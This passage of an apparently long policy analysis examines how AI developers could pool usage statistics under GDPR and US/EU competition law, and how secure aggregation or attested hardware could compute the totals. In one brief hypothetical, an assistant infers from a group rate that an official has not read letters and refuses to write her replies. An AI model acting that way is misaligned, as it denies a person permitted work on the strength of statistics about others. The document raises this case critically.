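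The GDPR makes it easier to reuse personal data for statistics. Under Recital 162, part of the law's introductory text, statistical results should be aggregate rather than personal data, and nobody should use them to support measures or decisions about a particular person. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties on their own. Still, a developer that used its figures to make decisions about individuals could lose the advantages of the statistical rules and would then have to justify the counting in some other way.

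Whether an instance makes such a decision depends on how it uses the figure. Suppose Claude follows the guideline suggested earlier and, when officials ask for a summary and replies, offers to pick out letters. The statistics then support a general rule, much as accident figures might support a speed limit. The official in Dunmere gets the offer because of what she asked for, and nobody has drawn a conclusion about her from the behaviour of others. This seems compatible with the recital.

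The case would be different if the instance reasoned that, because 60% of such officials never open the letters, she probably hadn't either, and that it should treat her accordingly. It would then be using the figure to draw a conclusion about one person. If it refused to write the replies for that reason, it would be hard to deny that it had made a decision about her. An offer she can ignore is a milder case, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it counts as a "measure". No court seems to have considered the question for an AI assistant.

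The EDPB's draft supports part of this distinction. In one example, a bank learns from anonymous records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay loans, and applies that pattern to a new applicant. The records can remain anonymous because the pattern doesn't come from the applicant's own data. In another example, "Green is a popular colour" is anonymous, but the inference "Connor likes green" is personal data about Connor. By the same logic, the national rate of unread letters would stay anonymous, but "this official probably hasn't read hers" would be personal data as soon as the instance inferred it or wrote it down.

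Under the draft, however, information can relate to people because of its purpose. For example, data about a house relate to its owner if a tax office uses them to set the owner's taxes. A national statistic seems too remote from the official for this to apply, since it isn't about her or anything connected to her. A statistic for her own small council would be much closer, especially if the developer supplied it to influence how she worked.

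Letting staff interpret a pattern therefore also has a legal advantage. Asking the official whether she has read the letters has one too, because the instance can then respond to her answer without using the group rate.

### Reusing conversations for a new purpose

Under the GDPR, a company must say why it collects personal data and may not later use it for an incompatible purpose. The official gave Claude the letters to get a summary. Counting her request so that other people's assistants can respond differently serves a separate purpose. The EDPB presumes that anonymization shares the legal basis of the original processing if it is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes, but a company would find that hard to claim here.

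Scientific research gets more freedom because the law presumes that reusing data for research is compatible with the original purpose. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) lists six factors that the EDPB uses to recognize research, including a proper method, results that others can check, independent researchers and a contribution to knowledge. Commercially funded work can qualify. The 2026 pilot would probably fit these factors well, since outside academics chose the questions and could publish what they found. A weekly feed that changes how a product behaves would fit them less well, even if it used the same software and produced the same numbers. Work that lacks one factor can still count as research, but the company has to explain why.

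The statistical rules are another possible route, within the limits of Recital 162. The safest route would be to tell users about the feed before collecting the conversations. Anthropic's help page on its analysis tool says that results may go to outside audiences or the public, and that the tool looks only at broad patterns, "never analyzing any specific individual or customer’s behavior". A note that told users how common a practice was would fit that description. Someone who had read the page might still be surprised to learn that the patterns could change the help they got.

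If Dunmere's council bought Claude for its staff as a business customer, the council would normally decide what happened to the letters, and Anthropic would process them on its behalf. The EDPB's draft treats data processed this way as personal for the supplier whenever the customer can identify the people in them. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) says that many software contracts let the supplier use "aggregated or anonymised" customer data to improve its products, and argues that such a clause won't work if the customer can still identify someone. It also says the EDPB's reasoning is hard to follow, because the same data could be anonymous for an independent recipient.

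The proposed reforms would not remove the issue. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that EU governments agreed in October on a negotiating position that keeps the current definition of personal data. That position would add an article on data from which a company has removed direct identifiers and preserve the distinction between suppliers and independent recipients.

A national total of 60,000 would still be anonymous for the council, which couldn't identify its own staff from it. To produce that total, though, Anthropic would have to read the council's data for its own purpose, which would require the council's permission and a legal basis. Many businesses would also worry about secrets that privacy law doesn't cover. Anthropic's threat model includes organizations because a cluster about an unannounced product could expose a company without identifying any person.

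The customers most likely to delegate decisions on a large scale are therefore the hardest to include. A developer could offer them a narrow agreement that covered only a few fixed counts, with no descriptions, and required each count to include a minimum number of organizations as well as people. A council might accept in return for the national figures.

### What users would accept

No survey seems to have asked users of AI assistants whether they would accept this use of their conversations. Their consent to other uses of their data is a poor substitute for asking them. The Claude Code users in the 2026 pilot had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, which is not the same as agreeing to a feed that influences how assistants treat other people. The professionals whose interviews Anthropic published had consented to publication, but that doesn't show they expected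 anyone to identify them.

Mehta warns that people may stop asking about mental illness, domestic violence or immigration if they think their questions could appear in published statistics, even in aggregate. *CanaryBench* didn't test this, but it is plausible. It would also distort the statistics, because if the people with the most to lose went elsewhere, their problems would appear to become rarer in the feed.

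A useful survey would ask about each step separately. People might be happy for a developer to count their requests and publish the total, less happy for an assistant to quote the total to a stranger, and opposed to an assistant giving them less help because of it. The survey should also describe the protection accurately. "Nobody will ever be able to identify you" overstates what differential privacy guarantees, and few people would understand "an epsilon of 1". A concrete comparison would be fairer, such as "If a published result had a 10% chance of appearing without your conversations, including them for a year could raise that chance to at most 27%."

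The survey would have to include people like Mrs Hale, who wrote to her council and may not know that an AI system read the letter.

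## What competition law allows rival developers to share

A developer can count only the conversations people have with its own models. Suppose that monthly requests from public bodies for consultation summaries fall from 60,000 to 45,000 at one developer and rise from a combined 40,000 to 70,000 at its two rivals. The first developer would tell its instances that the practice is declining, while the rivals would tell theirs that it is growing rapidly. Across all three developers, requests have risen by 15%, from 100,000 to 115,000, and up to half of the rivals' growth may come from officials who switched products.

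To find the total, the developers would have to share their figures with each other or with a third party who adds them up. Competition lawyers call this information exchange, and it can be illegal even if it doesn't involve prices and the developers mean well.

### How shared figures can replace competition

Two hypothetical companies sell AI assistants to councils, and each earns $10,000 a week at today's prices. If one quietly cuts its price, it wins customers and earns $15,000 a week until the other notices and cuts too. After that, each earns $8,000 a week. If neither cuts its price, each earns $520,000 over a year. A company that cuts its price earns $598,000 if its rival takes 26 weeks to notice, but only $423,000 if the rival notices after one week. The cut breaks even if the rival takes about 15 weeks to notice.

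If the two companies could see each other's weekly sales, each would spot a price cut almost at once, so neither would have much reason to make one. Councils would go on paying the higher price, even though the companies had never agreed on it. The shared data wouldn't need to include prices, because a sudden jump in one company's sales volume can reveal a discount.

Exchanging information can also help customers. For example, figures on total demand help companies decide how much capacity to build, and published prices let buyers compare. American and European law therefore permits some exchanges and forbids others, depending mainly on who takes part and what they share.

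### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves and judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. An understanding to exchange information can itself be the agreement Section 1 requires, so a court doesn't also have to find an agreement about prices.

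In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), 18 makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, what they had most recently charged or quoted a particular customer. Together they made about 90% of the boxes shipped from plants in the south-eastern United States. None had promised to stick to a price, but the Supreme Court still found a violation. A few sellers dominated the market, the boxes were interchangeable, and buyers chose on price, so a company that learned a rival's price tended to match it rather than go much lower.

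The Court took a more flexible view in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), a case about plasterboard makers who phoned each other to check the prices they were offering. It held that exchanging prices is not automatically illegal, because in some circumstances it makes markets more competitive. The most important factors in judging an exchange are the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. The Court considered current prices the most dangerous information to exchange.

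*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) shows how courts assess information shared between competitors. Fourteen oil companies, which employed 80 to 90% of the industry's workforce, had shared salary details through a consultant, and an employee argued that this held down pay. A federal appeals court allowed her case to proceed. It considered how current and specific the data were, and whether the public could see them. Old figures reveal less about a company's plans, and averages reveal less than individual figures. Publication helps because the other side of the market can use the data too. The oil companies' employees never saw the salary figures, so they could not use them to bargain.

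The AI industry has some of the features that worried these courts. Only a handful of developers make the leading models, and shareholdings connect some of the largest technology companies to them. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. But Felstead describes competition between developers as intense, and assistants differ from each other and change every few months. That should make silent coordination harder than it was for sellers of identical boxes.

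### Safety zones that no longer exist

For years, companies could avoid much of this analysis by following a recipe. In policy statements on health care from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages that met these conditions:

- A third party ran the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
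- At least five contributors stood behind each published statistic, and none supplied more than 25% of it.
- Nobody could work out an individual contributor's figure from the result.

The statements covered hospitals and doctors, but lawyers in other industries also followed them. The statements' numerical limits make it harder to work out one company's figure from a total. If only two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With five, each can learn only the sum of the other four. But if one of the five is much larger than the rest, the total will mostly reflect that company's figure, so the statements also capped each contribution.

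The 25% cap would be awkward for AI developers. Suppose one developer handles 60% of all conversations and four others handle 10% each. Consultation requests make up 1 in 10,000 conversations at the large developer and 5 in 10,000 at the others, so the true overall rate is 2.6 in 10,000. That figure breaks the cap because the large developer supplies 60% of the weight. Giving each developer an equal weight of 20% would satisfy the cap but produce a rate of 4.2 in 10,000, which is more than 60% too high.

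The Justice Department withdrew the health care statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that modern software could work out a competitor's strategy even from large amounts of old, aggregated data. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors, which had their own safety zones. Felstead reports that the agencies considered the guidelines outdated and that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against withdrawing them.

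Neither decision made any previously legal exchange illegal. A survey that meets the old conditions is probably still fairly safe, but a company's lawyers can no longer rely on the agencies' promise.

A more recent case is closer to aggregate usage context. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The software would have to stop using rival landlords' private data when recommending rents, and RealPage could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. Developers wouldn't necessarily have to meet the same terms, because usage counts aren't prices. Still, the settlement is stricter about the data a program uses while running than about its training data, and a shared usage figure in an instance's context would be data used while running.

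### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing but never reach an agreement. The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines explain how this applies to information exchange. Some exchanges, such as telling a rival about planned prices or future output, are harmful enough by nature that a regulator doesn't have to prove any effect on the market. For others, the regulator considers much the same factors as an American court, including how concentrated the market is and how old, detailed and public the data are. The guidelines set no fixed age at which data become harmless, because that depends on how quickly the market changes.

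A company can break the rules just by receiving information. If it learns a rival's plans and stays in the market, the law presumes that it took them into account, unless it publicly distanced itself or reported the matter. The same applies when the information passes through a consultant or a trade association.

In July 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about 14 banks in Portugal that had exchanged lending terms and volumes for more than a decade. Nobody had shown that the banks agreed on prices. The Court held that such an exchange can violate Article 101 by itself, without proof of its effects, if it includes, for example, the banks' intentions to change the margins they charge on loans.

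An older ruling is more relevant to usage figures because it involved no prices. Eight tractor makers with nearly 90% of the British market received detailed figures on each other's sales, broken down by model and small area. In 1998, the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision against them, because in such a concentrated market the figures let each maker see what its rivals were doing and respond.

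But the Court has also approved an exchange with a useful purpose, a Spanish register that let lenders check whether a borrower had unpaid debts. In 2006, it found that such a register is generally lawful if the market isn't highly concentrated, lenders can't identify each other from the data, and all lenders have access on equal terms. A pooled usage figure could meet the second and third conditions, but the developers could do little about how concentrated their market is.

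### Which usage statistics would carry the most risk

No court or regulator seems to have applied these rules to statistics about how people use AI. The table rates some example exchanges using the factors from the American and European cases. The ratings are estimates, and a lawyer would want more detail about each exchange.

| Statistic | What a rival could learn | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations in which officials ask for both a summary of objections and replies, pooled across five or more developers and published three months late | Almost nothing about any one developer | Low |
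| The same share for parish councils and for large cities | Roughly which public bodies are taking up AI | Low to moderate |
| Monthly change in the pooled share, a few weeks after the month ends | Whether demand for this kind of work is rising | Moderate |
| Each developer's own share | Which assistant officials prefer for this work | Moderate to high |
| Each developer's growth by industry | Which customers to pursue | High |
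| Each developer's use by customer segment, such as free users, small firms and ministries | A competitor's most valuable customers | High |
| Each developer's current number of conversations | Whether its latest price or product change worked | Very high |

The commercial sensitivity of a statistic depends on its subject as well as its format. A count of conversations in which an assistant confirmed someone's delusions has almost no commercial value, because no company is trying to increase sales for that use. Summarising consultations is ordinary, legal work that developers want councils to pay for, so a figure on how fast it is growing would interest any sales department. Structural effects mostly arise from such profitable uses, so statistics about these effects are more commercially sensitive than statistics about spam or hacking.

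The denominator can also be a problem. The 600 million conversations in the sample note for Dunmere are the developer's four-week volume on its consumer plans, the kind of figure in the last row of the table. A pooled note would be safer if it gave only the share, or a single denominator for all the developers combined.

A developer that puts only its own figures in its own instances' contexts has no agreement with anyone, so Section 1 doesn't normally apply. Competitors could still learn the figures by opening an account and asking the assistant. Under EU law, a company's own decision to make information genuinely public usually raises little concern, but it might raise more if several developers began publishing the same figures in response to one another.

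### Old enough for lawyers, fresh enough for instances

Competition law is more permissive about sharing old data, but an instance needs current data. A developer's own weekly feed would be at most about five weeks old. Under the former safety zone, a pooled figure would have to be more than three months (about 13 weeks) old. Even that might not be enough to protect competition in the earlier example of two companies, where a price cut was profitable only if the rival took at least 15 weeks to notice it.

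The delay matters more when a practice is growing faster. The table shows an old figure as a percentage of the true current one.

| Growth per month | Figure one month old | Three months old | Twelve months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 94% | 79% |
| 10% | 91% | 75% | 32% |
| 30% | 77% | 46% | 4% |

A three-month delay matters little when a practice spreads slowly, because an instance will give much the same help whether it sees 94% of the true figure or all of it. When a practice grows by 30% a month, the same delay leaves the instance with less than half the true figure, and this is also when early information would be most useful.

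A developer could partly make up for the delay by combining an old pooled figure with a recent one of its own. Suppose three months ago it had 60,000 consultation requests and all developers together had 150,000, or 2.5 times as many. If its own count is now 66,000, it can estimate a current total of 165,000 without any competitor disclosing recent data. But the estimate assumes each developer has kept the same share of this work. It would have failed in the example at the start of this section, where officials were moving to the rivals.

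### Sharing a figure and agreeing on a response

Developers that have a pooled figure might want to respond to it together. In the earlier example of 10,000 towns, rivals whose assistants agreed to every request could push the country past the 50% limit even if the first developer's assistant refused every one. Knowing the total would not help that developer keep the country within the limit unless its rivals also held back.

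Agreeing to do that would be much riskier than exchanging figures. If the developers promised each other that their assistants would decline such requests, they would be agreeing to supply less of a service, which courts often treat as harshly as price fixing. Even a promise that every assistant would offer to pick out five letters would be an agreement about a product feature. A court would probably judge that promise more leniently because it takes nothing away from the official, but councils could no longer choose an assistant that didn't make the offer.

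Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against members competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers who agreed to restrict consultation summaries for the sake of local democracy could expect a court to reject their argument for a similar reason.

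Lawyers see the same problem in proposals to slow down AI development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat coordinated commitments to develop models more slowly as agreements to restrict output or innovation. Lawfare discusses a less clear-cut case, Anthropic's public statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A developer could make a similar conditional statement about its assistant's behaviour in town halls. The more such a statement resembles an offer to competitors, the more it could look like a step towards an agreement.

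Developers can reduce the risk by each deciding separately how to respond to the figure they all receive. Even if they all end up offering officials a selection of letters, that similarity alone doesn't prove an agreement. Whoever produces the figure should therefore leave out any recommended response, including a threshold above which assistants should become more cautious. A legislature could also require a particular response, leaving the developers nothing to agree on.

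### The exemption debate of 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he thought the industry would benefit from a limited antitrust exemption for work on safety. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so. NDTV Profit reports that he compared these discussions to airlines helping each other with safety. The two positions may differ less than they seem, since discussing safety raises fewer legal problems than agreeing to slow development.

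Current and former officials were mostly sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one. Mondaq quotes his remark that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use the two together to keep out new ones. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing law deals with dangerous products and contains no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thought legitimate safety work needed no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

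Stanley Woodward, who now heads that division, was more encouraging. He said he would meet any leading developer with a concern, and that the administration was considering whether to update its 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. According to Perfil, none of the companies had asked for a meeting by then. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. They may have done so after Woodward spoke.

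Supporters of an exemption think legal uncertainty prevents useful cooperation that the law would allow. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes company lawyers who can't tell researchers what they may discuss, because the answer depends on the details and a review takes too long. The main example comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some safety information. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified about distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. He said antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

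The International Center for Law & Economics adds that the greatest harm from legal uncertainty is hard to see because it consists of projects that companies narrow, delay or abandon. Felstead gives a possible example from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models but used only those they had already released, perhaps because their lawyers worried about sharing anything newer.

Guidance from the agencies would not fully solve this problem because it wouldn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs, who can sue for three times their losses. The agencies announced in 2014 that competition law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but Congress still thought it necessary to pass a law protecting such sharing the next year.

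Opponents reply that companies have often used safety as an excuse for limiting competition. *The “Safety” Cartel* makes this argument about shared testing standards, since a company that helps decide when a model is safe enough to release can influence when its competitors' models reach the market. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson also doubted the companies' sincerity because they wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption.

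Some opponents accept that companies need more certainty but don't think Congress should provide it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, collects competition experts' views on agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities. Most rejected an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One pointed out that agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend an outdated law. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors and doesn't name them or count their answers, so this is only a rough indication of expert opinion. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

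Both sides rely on evidence that is hard to check. Much of the evidence that the law deters cooperation comes from companies that would benefit from an exemption, or from private remarks by their employees. According to a disclosure in the *Just Security* article, its authors' institute also gave input on a bill to create an exemption. Meserole's testimony is more specific, and lawyers at these companies are probably cautious. The opponents' evidence comes largely from other industries, and it shows that companies can abuse an exemption but not how likely they are to abuse a narrow one.

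The opponents have the better argument on usage statistics. Kanter's claim that the law already permits legitimate cooperation is doubtful for a joint slowdown but quite plausible for sharing a single old, pooled percentage. The supporters are right, though, that a cautious lawyer might still advise against sharing it.

### Whether the proposals would cover a structural effect

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would let companies exchange information about six kinds of risk:

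- theft, copying or weaponization of AI by certain foreign countries, including China
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the dangers above
- unauthorized access that creates one of these dangers or serves such a country

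None of these covers officials who use AI in ordinary ways and stop reading letters. The fourth comes closest, because Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will gradually lose control over institutions that run on AI. But the bill refers to control over the AI system itself. A ministry that could no longer switch off the system that paid its pensions might qualify. The case in Dunmere does not, because the official can stop using the AI at any time, and the harm to her town comes from nobody reading Mrs Hale's letter.

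The other conditions would also be difficult to meet. Companies would have to show that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. Sharing a figure that also helped a developer improve its product for councils could fail that test. Each recipient would need internal controls to limit other uses of the information, but supplying the figure to AI instances as usage context would let any user ask for it. The bill doesn't protect exchanges of price or cost information, and it doesn't mention usage volumes.

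It could, however, protect the feed from some kinds of manipulation. If developers found that a foreign government was planting false conversations to distort their figures, they might be able to warn each other under the sixth category, which includes attacks that use manipulated data. They would share details of the attack without sharing the usage figures.

The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) quotes endorsements of the bill from Google, several AI safety groups and Gail Slater, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division before Woodward. Slater acknowledged that sharing information between rivals can harm competition but thought the exemption was well designed to minimize that harm.

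It is uncertain whether the bill will become law. Banks and Schiff had proposed a similar text on 13 July as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the Congressional Record (2026). That earlier version would protect companies that exchange information to coordinate a delay, whereas the later bill would also let them "enter into agreements" to delay or limit the use of AI. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The final text was still under negotiation on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the final text omits the exemption and Congress doesn't pass the separate bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce that bill in a Congress with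 Democratic majorities in both houses.

The other possible sources of protection would cover usage statistics only in part.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Would it cover a pooled figure on AI-written consultation replies? |
|---|---|---|
| New guidelines on collaboration between competitors | The agencies asked for comments in February, but no replacement seems to have appeared | Possibly |
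| Update of the 2014 statement on cyber threats | Under consideration in September | Unlikely, because the statement concerns technical details of attacks |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Due to lapse on 11 December unless Congress extends it | No, for the same reason |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Before Congress, with a version reportedly in the defence bill | Almost certainly not |
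| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | In force | Partly, if developers set up a formal joint research project |
| Justice Department business review letter | Available on request | Yes, for the particular exchange that the developers describe |

The agencies' inquiry covers data sharing generally, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026), so it could produce useful guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that favours free markets, used the inquiry to ask for specific guidance on AI safety and security. But new guidelines could easily address model testing and cyberattacks without mentioning the effects of everyday use, so developers or researchers who want those effects included would have to ask for that.

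The research law in the table guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to a joint project, and it can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, but it doesn't exempt the project from competition law. It doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, as Felstead notes, or exchanges of information about sales or distribution that the research doesn't reasonably require. A formal study of how public bodies use AI might therefore qualify if it collected only the figures it needed. A permanent feed for a commercial product would have more trouble qualifying, much as it would under the research rules in EU privacy law.

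A business review letter looks like the most practical option. Companies describe a planned arrangement, and the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge it. *Just Security* criticizes the process for often taking months, but that delay matters less for a figure that will be at least three months old anyway than for a company that has just discovered an attack on its model. The letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits, and it would have no force in the EU, where developers would have to assess the exchange themselves or ask the Commission for informal guidance. Still, the Justice Department would have much less to object to in a request to share one delayed percentage, with no agreement on how to respond to it, than in a request to slow down the industry.

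## How developers could pool figures without showing them to each other

Even if the Justice Department cleared developers to share one delayed percentage, they would still need a way to calculate it. The arithmetic is simple, but somebody normally has to see every developer's figure to do it. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Who sees a developer's own figure | Freshness | Obstacle it removes | Obstacle it leaves |
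|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer publishes its figures | Everyone | Days to months, as each developer chooses | Rivals need no agreement with each other | Rivals can study the figures, and definitions differ |
| An independent body collects and combines them | The body's staff | Usually weeks or months | Rivals see only the result, and staff can question odd figures | Developers have to trust the body |
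| Secure aggregation | Nobody else | Minutes after the last submission | Developers don't need a trusted collector | Nobody can check what a developer submits |
| Hardware that outsiders can verify | Nobody else, if the hardware works as promised | Minutes after the last submission | One program can apply the same rules to everyone | Developers have to trust the chip's maker |

Lawyers would probably want the figures to be about three months old, so the speed of the last two designs matters less than it seems.

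The simplest design is for developers to publish their figures. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some usage statistics, but they choose what to release. According to *Grounding AI Policy*, a 2024 report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, AI companies withhold information on how people use their products partly to protect users and partly to keep it from competitors.

An independent body, such as a statistics office, a university or an industry association like the Frontier Model Forum, could pool the figures. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies already use the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models.

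An intermediary may not need the developers' cooperation. Databricks, a software company, runs a gateway through which thousands of businesses use models from several developers. It publishes each developer's share of this traffic, measured in tokens and in spending at list prices, and updated the figures on 2 November 2026. The figures cover business use that Anthropic's consumer samples miss, but only among Databricks' customers. They also name developers and even individual models, so developers can see their rivals' figures.

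### Secure aggregation with three developers

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of several parties' figures without revealing any individual figure. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a version at Google for mobile phones. They wanted to improve a phone keyboard's next-word predictions without Google's server seeing what any one phone had contributed. The same method can add up counts from companies.

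Suppose developers A, B and C have counted 120, 300 and 80 consultation requests from Dunmere's county. Before submitting anything, each pair privately agrees on a random number, called a mask. A and B choose 47, B and C choose 19, and C and A choose 5. One member of each pair adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it.

| Developer | True count | Masks | Number it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
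| A | 120 | +47 − 5 | 162 |
| B | 300 | −47 + 19 | 272 |
| C | 80 | −19 + 5 | 66 |
| Total | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The collector receives only 162, 272 and 66, which add up to the true total of 500. In general, if $x_u$ is developer $u$'s count and $p_{u,v}$ is the mask it applies for its pairing with $v$, then $p_{u,v} = -p_{v,u}$ and the masks cancel:

$$\sum_u \Big(x_u + \sum_{v \neq u} p_{u,v}\Big) = \sum_u x_u$$

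Masks as small as these would hide little, since 162 is fairly close to 120. In the real method, the developers draw masks from the whole range between 0 and a number $R$ larger than any possible total, and sums wrap around at $R$ like hours on a clock. With $R$ = 1,000 and masks of 871, 402 and 655, the developers would send 336, 831 and 333, each of which, on its own, could have come from any count. These add up to 1,500, which wraps around to 500.

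The method fails if a contributor drops out. Without C's submission, the collector in the first example would get 434 from A and B when their true total is 420, because the masks they share with C don't cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues have each contributor give the others encrypted pieces of its masks in advance, so that enough of them together can reconstruct a missing contributor's masks. But if C's masked submission of 66 was merely late, the collector could use the reconstructed masks to work out C's true figure of 80. Each contributor therefore adds another mask of its own, and the others will help remove either that mask or the shared ones, but not both.

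Much of this machinery exists to handle thousands of phones that can lose their connections. *DisAgg* (2026) explains that each contributor in the original protocol shares a mask with every other, so the work grows quickly with group size. Three developers would need only three shared masks, and ten would need 45. If one missed the deadline, the rest could start again with new masks.

### What the total gives away

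Bonawitz and colleagues promise that nobody learns anything beyond what they can work out from the total, but with three contributors they can work out a lot. A can subtract its own 120 from the total of 500 and learn that B and C had 380 between them. If A and B share their figures, they can subtract 420 and learn that C had exactly 80. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because A and B are using only the published total and figures they already had.

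Adding contributors helps hide C's count only if the newcomers have enough requests of their own. If seven small developers with two requests each joined, the total would be 514. A and B would then know that C and the seven newcomers had 94 requests between them, so they could still estimate C's count fairly closely.

The developers could add random noise to the total, but the noise that protects users is far too small to protect companies. For a single count in which each person appears once, with an epsilon of 1, the noise is typically about 1.4, so A and B would still know C's count to within a request or two.

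With typical noise of 50, A and B could infer only that C's count was probably between 30 and 130. The published total would usually be within 10% of the truth, which may be accurate enough for an instance. But an error of 50 is 63% of C's count and only 17% of B's, so the noise protects a small developer much better than the market leader. Hiding B's whole contribution with an epsilon of 1 would require typical noise of about 424, almost as much as the total.

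Who adds the noise also matters, because whoever adds it can subtract it again. If all three developers added noise of 29, the total would have the desired noise of about 50, but A and B could remove their own and leave only C's 29. To keep protection of 50 against both of them, C has to add noise of 50 itself. If the others do the same, the noise in the total rises to about 87. Averaging repeated totals also weakens the protection. If C's true count stayed level for a year, A and B could use twelve monthly totals with noise of 50 to estimate it to within about 14.

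### Hardware that outsiders can verify

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. In a process called remote attestation, the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A developer can inspect the program's source code, check that the fingerprint matches, and only then send its encrypted count. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest using such a processor for one small stage of their protocol, the exchange of keys, but it could also do the whole calculation.

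Unlike secure aggregation, a program in protected memory can do more than add. To get a percentage by secure aggregation, developers would have to total their consultation requests and all their conversations separately, and the collector would learn both totals. The program could release just the percentage. It could also withhold the result if there were too few contributors or if one accounted for too much of the total, and it could add noise that none of the developers knew.

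The same program could run in each developer's data centre, answer the agreed questions about a sample of conversations, and sign the resulting count. A and C would then know that the agreed program had produced B's count of 300, but not whether B had given it a fair sample.

These guarantees depend on the chip, and researchers have extracted secrets from several generations of such chips. The developers would also need somebody competent to read the program and approve each update. If they only need one percentage every quarter, a reputable independent body may be easier to trust.

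### Why masked figures can still break the law

Cryptography controls who sees the separate figures, but competition law also deals with what rivals can do with the result. Suppose next month's total is 560 and A's own count is still 120. However well the masks work, A can tell that its rivals' requests have risen by 16%, from 380 to 440, and might cut its price or send its sales staff to more councils.

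Singh, in a ProMarket article, raises a related concern about companies that share security findings made with one of Anthropic's models. The example here would also not have qualified for the withdrawn safety zone, because it has only three contributors and B supplies 60% of the total. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), ITIF asks the agencies to restore the safety zone's terms.

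In *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission*, a comment to the agencies, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, recommends that new guidance recognize aggregation, independent administrators and access controls as reasons for less concern. The safe harbour he proposes for sharing information is narrower. It covers what companies need to compare tools for privacy, security and moving data between services, so it may not cover a count of consultation requests.

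### A common set of questions

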